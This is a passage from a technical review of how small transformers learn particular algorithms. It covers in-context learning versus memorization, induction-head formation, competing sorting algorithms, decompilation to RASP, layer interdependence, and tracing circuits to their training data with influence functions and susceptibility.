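By the end of training, when the prompt attached the right label to the wrong character, the model chose that label over the other one in the prompt 98.7% of the time. When the right label was missing from the prompt, the model did barely better than chance, so it had learned almost no pure recall. When the labels in the prompt were swapped, the model followed the prompt at earlier checkpoints and the labels it had learned in training at later ones. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

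The later strategy is a large set of skip-trigrams. A second-layer head attends from X to the label 24, wherever it appears, and copies it to the output. An induction head, also in the second layer, does almost the same thing, but it attends to the label that follows an earlier X.

The difference is in the first layer. During in-context learning, each label attends to the character before it and picks up that character's identity. Later, each label attends to itself. Singh and colleagues think the first layer then adds a typical image of the label's character, which the second layer can match in the same way, but they couldn't confirm this directly.

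### Separating competition from cooperation

To find out which layer caused the change, the team combined weights from different checkpoints of the same run. Giving earlier checkpoints the second layer and output matrix from the end of training made little difference to their behavior, except at the very start of training. When the team kept the embeddings and first layer from one checkpoint and took the rest from later ones, the behavior stayed as it was at that checkpoint. So the strategies compete for the first layer and share the second. Singh's 2025 thesis, *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, describes the strategies as sharing two of the induction circuit's three subcircuits.

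Sharing parts could also help in-context learning form. To test this, the team reassigned the labels in every prompt, so that only in-context learning could work. The model then plateaued for a long time, although the same architecture had quickly learned to use the prompt when fixed labels made another strategy possible. When the team gave the model the second layer and output matrix from the end of the original run and froze them, it learned quickly.

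That second layer came from a model that had once used in-context learning, which might be why it helped. To test this, the team trained another model on prompts where the context-constrained strategy worked but in-context learning did not. Its second layer also allowed a new model to learn in-context learning, but only when the layer was taken from a checkpoint between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. Before that, the layer was too undeveloped to help, and afterwards it had probably become too specialized.

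The team also continued training this second model on the original bursty prompts. In-context learning appeared and then faded when this training started from early checkpoints, but it never appeared when training started from later ones. A partly formed context-constrained strategy therefore helps in-context learning, while a fully formed one blocks it.

To show how both effects can arise in one run, Singh and colleagues extended the product abc that had illustrated the induction head's plateau. With single numbers instead of vectors, the formula is

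loss = [(1 − abc)² + μ] · (1 − dbc)² + κa²d²

Here b and c are the shared second-layer steps, a is the first-layer step for in-context learning, and d is the first-layer step for the context-constrained strategy. The last term penalizes having both a and d. In the team's version, d is a longer vector than a, so it takes longer to learn.

Suppose in-context learning forms first, so that a = b = c = 1 and d = 0. The loss is then μ, which the team set to 0.1. This remaining loss makes d grow, and eventually a returns to zero and the loss reaches zero. If μ were zero, in-context learning would bring the loss to zero by itself, and nothing would replace it.

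The formula suggests that in-context learning should last if it can solve the task as well as the competing strategy. In the original data, in-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character, while the competing strategy matches a drawing to a fixed label. The team therefore made the relevant example in the prompt identical to the query, but kept all 20 drawings of each character in the training set. In-context learning then persisted in the small model. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model, though fading is slower at that size.

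Variation between drawings therefore helps in-context learning get started by slowing memorization, but it also makes matching less exact, which makes the model more likely to lose in-context learning later. This may be why in-context learning declined more steeply in the 2023 experiments when there were more drawings per character.

### Why training can stay on a low-dimensional surface

Musat and colleagues proved a result about this competition for a class of tasks in which the model predicts the next token from a list of short blocks of tokens. The class includes ordinary induction, matching longer phrases, and following a chain of pairs from A to B and then from B to C.

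As with the earlier 19-dimensional result, the proof uses symmetry. Suppose the common tokens come in fixed pairs, such as "salt" and "pepper" or "king" and "queen", and all pairs are statistically alike. Swapping one pair with another throughout the data doesn't change its statistics, so the average gradient is the same for every pair. A weight matrix can then relate tokens in only two useful ways, by linking each token to itself or to its partner. Each block also starts at a random position, so position is useful only within a block. When blocks have two tokens, a head can attend to the same position or the previous one.

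These four basic operations limit how the weights can change. In a model with two attention layers and one head in each, the first layer can apply the four operations to the original embeddings, which gives 4 directions. In the second layer, the query and the key can each use either the original embeddings or the first head's output, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 more. The output layer can read four versions of the token information and link each to the same token or its partner, which adds 8, for a total of 28. If the weights start as a combination of these directions, every average gradient step keeps them on this 28-dimensional surface.

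In the team's experiment, only four directions grew much. Three of them, α, β and γ, form an induction head. The fourth, δ, links the current token directly to its usual partner, so it stores associations in the weights. With only α, β and γ, the model scored 75% on the in-context test, compared with 77% for the whole model. With only δ, it scored 99% on stored pairs and 1% on the in-context test. The whole model scored only 22% on stored pairs, probably because the induction head's answer usually outweighed the stored one.

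### How rare tokens change the delay

In this model, the stored associations form first, and they slow the induction head by answering some of the training questions. Let f be the share of tokens that are rare, meaning that the model never sees the same one in two different sequences. Let g be how often a common token's correct answer differs from its usual partner. Once the model has fully learned the associations, the theorem gives

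gradient for the induction head = [f + (1 − f)g] × its gradient without stored associations

The factor in brackets is the share of questions that the stored associations can't answer. The loss on all other questions is already close to zero, so they contribute almost no gradient to the induction head.

The theorem is about gradients, not time. But under plain gradient descent, if the gradients for α, β and γ all shrink by the same factor, the induction head takes longer to form in proportion. Assuming that the associations are in place from the start, this gives:

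| Share of rare tokens, f | Formation time if g = 0 | Formation time if g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 times as long | 1.7 times as long |
| 10% | 10 times as long | 3.6 times as long |
| 1% | 100 times as long | 4.8 times as long |

Rare tokens matter most when common tokens have fixed partners. If common tokens often have other partners, the induction head gets a useful gradient from them too. Chan and colleagues found something similar when they gave each character several labels. With Adam, the delays would probably be shorter than in the table, because Adam rescales small gradients.

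A related theorem covers burstiness. If the relevant pair appears b times among many irrelevant ones, the induction head's gradient is about b times as large as when it appears once. The approximation is rough for Chan and colleagues' prompts, where three of only eight examples were relevant.

### What the theorems assume

The surface result assumes that the pairs are interchangeable, that the blocks appear at independent random positions, and that the rare tokens get new random embeddings in every sequence. It also assumes that the embeddings are perpendicular and equally long, and that each head uses a single matrix in place of its query and key matrices. Finally, it assumes that the matrices that move information between positions are fixed and write to separate parts of the residual stream. Musat and colleagues only sketch how to extend the proof to models that learn these matrices.

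As with the 19-dimensional result, only experiments, not the proof, show that weights elsewhere move toward the surface.

The formula for the delay also assumes that the vocabulary is very large and that the query's usual partner doesn't appear among the irrelevant pairs. Dropping the second assumption adds an error of roughly the number of pairs in the prompt times the share of common tokens, divided by the number of different common tokens. The team's experiment used four pairs, 16 common tokens and 90% rare tokens, so the error would be about 4 × 0.1/16 = 0.025, which is small next to a factor of 0.9. With only 10% rare tokens, the error would be about 0.23, more than twice the factor of 0.1 that the formula gives when g = 0, so the longest delays in the table are the least certain.

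The theorem also describes only competition. The stored associations go straight from the current token to the output, so they share no parts with the induction head and can't help it form the way the shared second layer did in Singh and colleagues' model. The order also differs, since in-context learning came before the stored labels in that model, perhaps because it had to memorize 12,800 characters instead of 16 common tokens. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because a model of width 64 can't give that many characters perpendicular vectors.

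## How depth, width and initialization decide which algorithm is learned

Two models trained on the same data can learn different algorithms if they differ in size or starting weights. Depth limits which algorithms are possible. Induction heads, for instance, need two layers because one head has to use another's output. But many models have more layers than their task requires, and this limit doesn't determine how training uses the extra layers.

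### What a given depth makes possible

If each step of a computation uses the previous step's result, the model needs enough layers to carry out the steps in order. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calculates the number of steps needed to predict text in an artificial language whose grammar builds each sentence as a tree. One symbol expands into two, each of those expands into two more, and after four rounds the sentence has 16 tokens. The best predictor works up the tree from the tokens it has seen, estimating the hidden symbols at each level, and then works back down to the next token. For a tree with L levels, this takes 2L − 1 steps, or seven when L is 4.

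If every tree has the same shape, a shortcut replaces the downward pass with one step, so L + 1 = 5 steps are enough. Doshi and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on two such languages that shared the upper levels of their grammar. When no sentence mixed the languages, the models' internal vectors resembled the five-step algorithm. When the team swapped about a tenth of the phrases for their translations, the vectors resembled the seven-step one. The depth a model needs can therefore depend on the data as well as the task.

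Doshi and colleagues also trained models of different depths on the same data and measured how similarly each layer represented a sentence and its translation. The similarity was low in the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell again in the later ones. Deeper models showed the same curve spread over more layers. Doshi and colleagues conclude that transformers stretch one computation over all their layers, although they expect predictions to get worse below some minimum depth. The curve shows where information appears in the model, but not whether the model would fail without any particular layer.

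### Two ways to sort a list

Some models leave a layer unused. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers, a task that one attention layer can do. The models had one head per layer, MLP layers and no information about position. After a separator, they had to output the numbers from smallest to largest, one at a time. All runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

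The trained models sorted lists of 16 perfectly. When Gatmiry and colleagues ablated the second attention layer, some models still sorted every list and the others sorted almost none, with hardly any in between. Ablating the first attention layer broke all of them. They call the models that still sort without the second attention layer single-stage and the others two-stage. On lists longer than 16, the two-stage models stayed almost perfect and the single-stage models failed.

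One layer can sort a list such as 9, 3, 14, 5. After outputting 5, the model must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than 5. A head can do this if its attention score is highest for numbers just above the current one and falls as they get larger. If the score drops by 0.5 for each unit, 9 gets 92% of the attention and 14 gets 8%. If the list instead contains 6, 7, 8 and so on without a break, 6 gets only about 39%, because the next numbers have scores close to its own.

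Attention in single-stage models is similarly spread out. It falls mostly on the right number but partly on larger ones, and the model often answers correctly even when a wrong number gets the most attention. Gatmiry and colleagues therefore suggest that attention picks out a few candidates and the MLP layers and unembedding choose among them.

In two-stage models, the first layer also finds a likely next number, but at typical gaps it passes that number to the second layer as an upper limit. In the example, if the first layer attends to 9, the second layer only has to search between 5 and 9. If the first layer attends to 14 instead, 9 is still within the range. At typical gaps, the first layer attended to the right number about 86% of the time and the second about 99.5%.

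The team tested this by forcing the first layer to attend to a chosen number when the current number was 250. The number that the second layer favored usually lay between 250 and the chosen number. It rose with the chosen number but leveled off near 300. So the second layer follows the limit only when the limit is fairly close to the current number, as it normally would be in training.

### Why small gaps matter

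When K different numbers come from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbors in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and a fraction K/N of the gaps are 1. With 16 numbers out of 256, the average gap is about 15 and one gap in 16 is 1. With 128 numbers, half the gaps are 1. A model trained on short lists can therefore handle small gaps badly and still have a very low training loss, but it makes many more errors on longer lists.

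Single-stage models fail on small gaps, even in short lists. When trained on lists of 32 numbers and tested on 32 consecutive numbers, they got 89% of the positions right, or three to four errors per list. Two-stage models made no errors, although such a list would practically never occur in training.

Two-stage models appear to use their layers differently for small and large gaps. In most of them, ablating the second attention layer left accuracy at 100% where the gap was 1, so the first layer can find the immediate neighbor without the second. Another test redirected each layer's attention to a wrong number. Redirecting the second layer usually changed the answer to that number, but redirecting the first layer, without changing what it passed to the second, had this effect only when the gap was small. A minority of two-stage models needed both layers even at a gap of 1.

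Attention also stays narrower in two-stage models. On lists eight times the training length, their first layer gave noticeable weight to about 3 numbers on average, compared with almost 9 in single-stage models.

### What tips a model toward one algorithm

With both layers' starting weights drawn at a scale (standard deviation) of 0.01, 26% of 100 seeds became two-stage. Small changes to one layer's scale decided the outcome completely:

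| Change | Share of two-stage models |
|---|---|
| None: both layers start at 0.01 (numbers up to 128) | 26% |
| Second layer starts at 0.013 | 100% |
| First layer starts at 0.012 | 0% |
| Numbers up to 64 | Almost none |
| Numbers up to 512 | Most |
| Width 32 (numbers up to 256) | 100% |
| Width 80 (numbers up to 256) | 0% |

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that larger starting weights produce larger gradients, so the layer that starts larger develops first. If the first layer solves the task by itself, little loss remains to train the second. This would be a race like the one between copying and memorizing. In single-stage models, the second layer almost never attends to the number the model goes on to predict, as expected if that layer never received a useful gradient. Measuring both layers' attention at many checkpoints would test the explanation more directly.

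The initialization scale shared by both layers also affects which algorithm is learned, but less predictably. With very small starting weights, about half the seeds produced two-stage models, and with very large ones almost none did. In between, the fraction rose and fell. A larger second layer does not always help. At a scale of 0.013, some two-stage models relied too heavily on the second layer and did worse on long lists.

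The team explains the effects of range and width by proposing that a model uses the second layer when the task is hard for its size. A larger range makes neighboring numbers harder to tell apart, while a wider model has more room to represent them differently. The two outcomes were equally likely at a width of about 61. But the initialization scale and learning rate seem to have stayed the same at every width. A wider layer adds up more terms, so widening it at a fixed scale makes its outputs larger early in training, much as raising the scale would. Repeating the experiment with µP, which adjusts both settings to the width, would show how much of the effect comes from capacity.

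Results from varying the length of the training lists also support the explanation based on gaps. Two-stage models trained on lists of 16 or more numbers out of 256 could sort all 256. Those trained on only four numbers varied widely, and none generalized perfectly, but they tended to do better when their first layer attended more to the input list at a gap of 1 (a correlation of 0.77). Single-stage models trained on lists of 64 could sort consecutive numbers perfectly. But every model failed above a certain gap, and that limit was lower for models trained on longer lists.

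### Adding more layers or heads

Four-layer models also varied in how many layers they needed. With equal starting scales, some of the 50 seeds needed two attention layers, some three and some all four, but none needed only one. When the team halved the starting scale of the last three layers, 14 seeds used only the first layer. These 14 failed on longer lists, and all the others succeeded. But the four-layer models didn't seem to divide the work by gap size, so the explanation for two-layer models may not apply to them.

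With a second head in each layer, all the models that Gatmiry and colleagues trained could sort longer lists, including those with only one layer. The failure of single-stage models therefore comes from relying on one attention head rather than on one layer. This limits what the result implies for language models, which have many heads per layer.

Spare heads also behaved differently from spare layers. In one-layer models with two heads, removing either head eliminated most of the model's accuracy in all 20 seeds, even though one head would have been enough for the task. Removable heads became common only in layers with four or eight heads.

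### Does the simpler solution generalize better?

Researchers often expect simpler solutions to generalize better, and a single-stage model is simpler in that it uses fewer layers. Sorting is a counterexample, but when the team trained the same architecture to find the smallest of 16 numbers, which ranged up to 4,096 and could repeat, the single-stage models did better on longer lists.

The two-stage models failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which becomes more likely as lists get longer. The single-stage models were worse with repeated numbers, possibly because the attention on each copy adds up. If the runner-up appears n times, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if its score is higher by more than ln n, which is 2.3 for 10 copies and 4.6 for 100. The extra layer may help produce differences this large.

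A third task was making change by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12, the remainders for 18 are 6, 1 and 0. As in sorting, models that relied more on the second layer tended to handle larger sets of coins better, but the link was weaker and many models fell between the two types.

The number of layers a model uses therefore doesn't predict how well it generalizes. Generalization depends on which inputs the model gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common outside the training data. The number of layers is also a crude measure of simplicity, and the LLC might rank the two sorting algorithms differently.

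### How the spacing of numbers shapes the heads

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) measured the LLC in a sorting model. Their transformer had one attention layer with two heads and no MLP layers, and it sorted ten different numbers between 0 and 50. They tracked each head's query-key table (where it attends) and output-value table (what it copies) through training.

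The model learned to sort within about a hundred steps, with both heads copying overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads divided the range between them. One might copy the lowest and highest numbers, and the other those in the middle. Urdshals and Urdshals call this vocabulary-splitting. The LLC fell during the split, which suggests that the divided solution is simpler than the overlapping one. The split and the fall in LLC also occurred without weight decay, so pressure toward small weights can't be the only cause.

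The spacing of the numbers affected how finely the heads divided the range. In the example where the score drops by 0.5 per unit, the scores of two neighbors differ by that slope times the gap between them, so smaller gaps need a steeper slope. Urdshals and Urdshals reason that a head can have a steeper slope if it covers shorter stretches of numbers. When they varied the average gap over roughly a factor of ten, the average slope times the average gap stayed nearly constant, and the stretches grew longer as the gaps grew. They didn't test the explanation by changing the slopes directly.

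The variance of the gaps affected whether the heads split the range. In one set of experiments, the variance changed while the average gap stayed close to 5. Up to a variance of about 7, one head did nearly all the sorting and the other had almost no effect. Between about 7.6 and 10.5, one head copied the right number and the other showed copy-suppression, meaning it lowered the logit of whatever number it attended to. From about 10.8 upward, the heads split the range.

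Urdshals and Urdshals propose that weight decay shrinks one head because the other can sort evenly spaced lists almost perfectly. If the weaker head still has some use, it ends up making a small correction across the whole range. Ablating the copy-suppressing head didn't reduce accuracy, but it made the model slightly less confident. In GPT-2, by contrast, researchers found evidence that copy-suppression reduces overconfidence.

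The average and variance of the gaps don't by themselves determine which algorithm the model learns. When the researchers removed widely spaced lists from the data, giving an average gap of 2.4 and a variance of 2.7, the model learned copy-suppression. When they used lists of 22 numbers instead, the values were almost the same (2.3 and 2.6), but the model learned vocabulary-splitting. List length or the exact distribution of gaps must matter too. The researchers tested only three seeds of the main model and didn't study seeds systematically for the other models.

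In their results too, the simpler solution generalized worse, perhaps because it was specialized for closely spaced numbers. The model with copy-suppression ended with a much lower LLC than the model that split the range, but on lists with the range-splitting model's spacing, it did much worse than that model.

### Translating a model into a short program

In the studies of sorting, researchers inspected each model by hand. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) automated much of this work in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A "select" operation scores pairs of positions, an "aggregate" operation averages information using those scores, and an element-wise operation changes the information at one position, as an MLP layer does.

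The method first rewrites the whole transformer as a program, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the layers. The only approximation is replacing the normalization layers with simpler linear operations. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent character, a one-layer model with four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model with four heads becomes a program of about 16 million lines.

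The method then removes every line it can while keeping the program's answers the same as the model's. Where possible, it also replaces the remaining tables of numbers with simple rules, such as "attend where the key equals the query". Huang and colleagues count a translation as successful if the program's output matches the model's on at least 90% of inputs. Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to the same three lines, which count the characters and output the most common one. For copying a list with no repeated items, the method recovered an induction head.

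The sorting program resembles the single-stage algorithm. It attends to numbers just above the current one, averages them and picks the one with the most weight. When no larger number remains, attention spreads evenly and the program outputs an end marker.

Yet the model this program came from, which had one layer and one head, could sort longer lists, as could all ten seeds of that design. The training data probably explains the difference from Gatmiry and colleagues' single-stage models. Huang and colleagues trained on lists of up to 50 numbers out of 150, so as many as a third of the gaps were 1, compared with a sixteenth for lists of 16 out of 256. Their model was also much wider, with a width of 256. It was less accurate on lists of up to 50 numbers (97.8%) than on longer ones (100%), which would make sense if its errors came from the large gaps that only short lists contain. Two models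 can therefore follow the same outline but generalize differently, depending on how sharply their attention separates neighboring numbers.

### Which models translate

Huang and colleagues trained models with 1, 2 or 4 layers, 1, 2 or 4 heads, and widths of 16, 64 or 256. With two learning rates and two dropout rates, that makes 108 combinations per task. They trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on up to 150. In eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one combination worked on the longer inputs. Among the models they kept for analysis, their method could translate all of those that worked on longer inputs and none of the others. In a second set of 17 tasks, which involved recognizing simple artificial languages, 14 models worked on longer inputs. The method translated nine of these and none of the other three.

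Larger models weren't reliably better. A model with two layers, one head and a width of 64 could copy lists without repeats at almost every length tested. One with four layers, four heads and a width of 256 was perfect up to 50 tokens but got nothing right above 100. The two models also differed in learning rate and dropout, so depth may not explain the gap. The team mostly kept the best model for each task, so the published results can't isolate the effect of depth, heads or width, although results from the full grid of models could.

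Part of the link between translation and generalization comes from the test, which required the program to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which a failing model's answers may follow no pattern. When the team required a match only up to 50 tokens, they could translate three of six models that were accurate at those lengths but failed on longer inputs. They still could not translate the other three, so some models do seem to reach correct answers in a more complicated way. After retraining with new seeds, a few models could be translated but did not generalize, and the reverse was true of a few others.

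So far the method works poorly for following an algorithm through training. In two copying tasks, it couldn't translate most checkpoints before the final one because their normalization layers still did something the linear version couldn't reproduce. This happened even with checkpoints that already handled many of the longer inputs.

### Do layers in language models depend on one another?

The sorting experiments test for a spare layer by removing it. Kim and Lim (2026) developed a finer measurement in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, which is how much of a layer's output exists only because of what earlier layers added. They applied it to language model checkpoints.

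Let h be the residual stream and let g₁(h) and g₂(h) be what two consecutive layers add to it. The joint part is

g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

which is what the second layer adds after the first has run, minus what it would add if the first were missing. As a toy example, let h be the number 1. The first layer adds 2, and the second adds the square of whatever it reads. The second layer then adds 9 after the first layer and 1 without it, so the joint part is 8. Dividing by what the second layer actually adds gives 8/9 ≈ 0.89. If the second layer added the same amount either way, the result would be zero.

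For three layers, the calculation starts with the result of running all three, subtracts the result of each pair, adds back the result of each single layer and subtracts the original input. The remainder is the part that requires all three. Kim and Lim did this for groups of two to six adjacent layers in five Pythia models, one OLMo model and Amber, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

The joint part grew during training in all 35 combinations of model and number of layers. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, it rose from 0.35 to 0.62 for pairs of layers and from 0.02 to 0.98 for runs of six. The joint part can partly cancel other parts, so these values aren't shares of the layer's output, and some exceed 1. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the growth began only after about 2.1 billion tokens. Induction heads form in Pythia around then, but they are unlikely to account for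 a change across runs of six layers.

The team then subtracted the joint part from the residual stream. In all 35 cases, this raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. In the largest Pythia model, removing the joint part for three layers multiplied perplexity by 809, while subtracting the random vector doubled it. The differences were much smaller in Amber, where removing the joint part for four layers, for example, multiplied perplexity by 1.1, compared with 1.04 for the random vector. A random vector is a fairly weak comparison, since it may mostly point in directions that later layers ignore. Removing an equally large piece of the layer's ordinary output would be a stricter test.

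The growth also has more than one possible explanation. The measurement adjusts for the size of the last layer's output but not of the earlier layers' outputs. If earlier layers add larger vectors as training goes on, later layers will respond to them more. Skipping layers also gives the remaining ones inputs they never received in training. Kim and Lim leave open whether joint computation makes a model more capable or is a by-product of learning harder tasks.

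Their result is compatible with Doshi and colleagues' finding that extra layers only stretch a computation. In a stretched computation, each layer can depend heavily on the one before while doing only a small part of a step, so strong dependence doesn't show that a deeper model has learned a longer algorithm. The two studies also varied different things, since Doshi and colleagues compared finished models of different depths and Kim and Lim compared checkpoints of the same model.

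A researcher could combine them by training models of 8, 12 and 16 layers on the artificial languages, where the number of steps is known, and measuring the joint part in each. Ablating layers one at a time would then show whether the model needs the extra layers, as in two-stage sorting.

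## Finding and changing the training data that builds a circuit

In the sorting experiments, researchers could vary the gaps between numbers because they generated the data themselves. With ordinary text, they don't know which of millions of passages to vary. They could instead start from a circuit and search the training data for the text that helped build it.

A convincing test of whether particular text builds a circuit requires changing the data and retraining the model. Inspecting the batches from just before the circuit formed isn't enough, because they may contain many repeated phrases but also contain brackets, web links and rare words, and the circuit might have been about to form whatever came next. The researcher removes the suspected text, keeps the same starting weights, data order and learning rate, and compares the result with a second run that lost the same amount of randomly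 chosen text. Without the second run, a delay in the circuit's formation could mean only that the model had less to learn from. A stricter control instead removes text that shares the obvious features of the suspected text, such as its subject and repeated phrases.

Nobody can afford a training run for every passage, so researchers first need a cheap estimate of which passages matter.

### Influence functions

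An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Suppose training has ended at the weights where the average loss L is lowest, so its gradient is zero. Now give one example, whose own loss is ℓ, a small extra weight ε. The minimum moves by some amount Δ, and the total gradient must be zero again at the new minimum:

HΔ + ε∇ℓ ≈ 0

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Solving for the shift gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓ. If f is any smooth function of the weights, its change is approximately its own gradient times Δ. Dividing by ε gives the example's influence on f:

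influence = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

For example, a model with one weight w and two training examples, with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w − 3)², has its lowest average loss at w = 2, where H = 1. The second example's gradient there is 2 − 3 = −1, so the formula predicts that w rises by ε. If f = w², its gradient at w = 2 is 4, and so is the influence. The estimate is good only for small ε. With ε = 0.1, the formula predicts that f rises by 0.40, and the true rise is 0.37. With ε = 1, it predicts a rise of 4, but the true rise is 2.25.

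The derivation doesn't strictly apply to a neural network checkpoint from the middle of training, because the checkpoint isn't at a minimum of the loss. The Hessian is also far too large to invert, with about 200 trillion entries for a model with 14 million weights. EK-FAC approximates each layer's part of the Hessian by combining two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together.

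### Tracing one head to its training text

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) uses influence functions to explain individual attention heads. Researchers had previously used them mostly to explain a model's predictions. In this paper, f measures what one head does, and the gradients and Hessian cover only that head's weights. For an induction head, f is the amount by which the head itself raises the logit of the correct next token in a repeated random sequence. For a previous-token head, f is the head's average attention to the previous token.

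Restricting the calculation to one head makes it much smaller. In Pythia-14M, a head's query and key matrices have 8,192 weights, so their Hessian has 67 million entries. The two EK-FAC matrices that approximate it have about 20,000 entries in total.

The team trained the four smallest Pythia models with the official settings, but saved more checkpoints around the time when induction heads form. They then scored every training sequence in that window:

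| Model | Steps scored | Sequences scored | Top-ranked sequences used | GPU-hours for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000 to 1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 12 |
| 31M | 0 to 1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 14 |
| 70M | 0 to 999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 17 |
| 160M | 0 to 799 | 819,200 | 100,000 added or 80,000 removed | 47 |

The sequences with the most positive influence on induction heads were highly repetitive. They included XML files with long encoded strings, program code, LaTeX, database rows and apparent garbage such as "AczgAczgAczg". In the 14-million-parameter model, the top tenth of the positively scored sequences accounted for up to half of the total positive influence.

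### Removing and adding the text

To test the scores, Chen and colleagues retrained the models with altered data. In some runs they removed the top-ranked sequences by ignoring their gradients, and in others they inserted extra copies. Removing the sequences delayed or weakened the induction head, while adding copies made it form sooner. Removing random sequences had almost no effect, and adding random ones didn't speed up formation in the same way. Removing or copying the top-ranked text for previous-token heads had similar effects on those heads.

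The top-ranked text affected when the induction head formed but not whether it formed, since the altered runs eventually reached about the same induction scores. Even when Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of the sequences in the window, the score still rose. They describe the text as both necessary and sufficient for the circuit, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

The timing of the text within the window also mattered little. Influential sequences were spread evenly throughout, even though the induction score jumped suddenly, so a search of the batches just before the jump would have found nothing unusual. The team replaced the influential sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later in the window. These worked better than random replacements, regardless of where in the window they came from. Induction heads seem to form once the model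 has trained on enough useful text, and repetitive text is more useful per sequence.

To test whether any repetitive text would work as well, the team built a stricter control, matching the added text to the top-ranked sequences for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, subject, and unpredictability. The top-ranked sequences still had a larger effect. The scores therefore contain more information than a count of repeated phrases, though it isn't clear what that information is. Part of it seems to concern copying, because the selected text worked less well when the team scored sequences only by their effect on where the head attends and left out what it copies.

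In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads in these runs. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning, but they acknowledge that something else could be responsible. Repetitive text could also train other parts of the model that use context, and changing the data affects all of them at once. The runs are therefore good evidence that repetitive text speeds up the development of induction heads and in-context learning, but weaker evidence that the heads cause in-context learning.

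Measuring a single head can also be misleading. In the 14-million-parameter model, changing the data shifted the induction scores of all the heads mostly in the same direction, each by about 0.1 at most. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. Someone who tracked only the weakened head would have overestimated the damage to the circuit.

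### Writing new text that speeds up the circuit

If repetitive structure matters more than subject, artificial text with the same structure should have a similar effect. The team gave the 2,000 top-ranked sequences from the smallest model to a language model, which extracted about 900 templates and wrote programs to generate new text from them. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the window in all four models, for example from 0.43 to 0.49 in the smallest and from 0.51 to 0.56 in the largest.

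The largest model's score rose more with templates from the smallest model than with its own, which raised it only to 0.52. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful structure is the same at every size. However, they report no error ranges, and a difference of 0.04 could be due to chance.

Adding artificial text worked better than adding the top-ranked natural text for up to 50,000 sequences, but worse at 100,000. The team thinks the limited set of templates became too repetitive for the model to learn anything more from them.

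### Susceptibility

A second approach uses susceptibility, the estimate behind the Embryology plots of how a head would respond if some text became slightly more common.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, begin with a cloud of weight settings around the trained weights w*. The probability of a setting w is proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

so settings with a low loss that lie close to w* are the most likely. The same random walk that estimates the LLC draws samples from this cloud. Let φ be the rise in average loss when only one head's weights move and all the others stay fixed. For a token in its context, with loss ℓ, the head's susceptibility is

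χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. Suppose the walk visits three settings, where φ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and ℓ − L is −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The average product is 0.0067 and the average of ℓ − L is zero, so χ = −0.0067.

When the token becomes more common, settings that predict it badly become less likely. If φ tends to be high in those settings, its average falls, so the response is negative, which explains the minus sign. Baker and colleagues prove that this covariance equals the rate at which the average of φ changes, up to a constant factor.

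After researchers subtract each head's mean, a negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, because changes that damage the head also make the token less likely. A positive value suggests that the head favors other tokens. To measure a head's response to a whole pattern, such as repeated phrases, researchers average the values of the tokens in that pattern.

### Finding groups in a response table

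The responses of many heads to many patterns form a table, called the response matrix. A made-up example with two heads and two patterns shows how to read it:

| | Repeated phrases | Word endings |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | −3 | 1 |
| Head B | 1 | −3 |

The four numbers average −1, which is the response the heads share. Subtracting it leaves −2 and 2 for head A, and 2 and −2 for head B. The table is therefore the sum of one part in which the heads respond alike and another in which they respond in opposite ways. A third head, C, with responses of −2 and 0 would have −1 and 1 after the same subtraction. These have the same signs as head A's values, so A and C belong in the same group, although C responds more weakly.

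Principal component analysis splits a large table into parts, called components, and orders them by how much of the table's variation they explain. Each component links a set of heads with a set of patterns.

### Recovering the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues applied this to the two-layer, 16-head model with 3 million parameters whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, patents, emails and legal opinions, and analyzed the two layers separately.

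The first component explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads shared it, and it separated the starts of words from their endings. The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it contrasted repeated phrases with word endings. The five heads that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit were on one side of it, and the other 11 were on the opposite side. Random signs would almost never divide 16 heads this way, and the same component identified the induction circuit in all four seeds.

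The third component was less clear. It involved closing brackets. Earlier ablations had identified three of the five heads on one side as bracket heads but not the other two, although one of those two handles patterns that resemble brackets.

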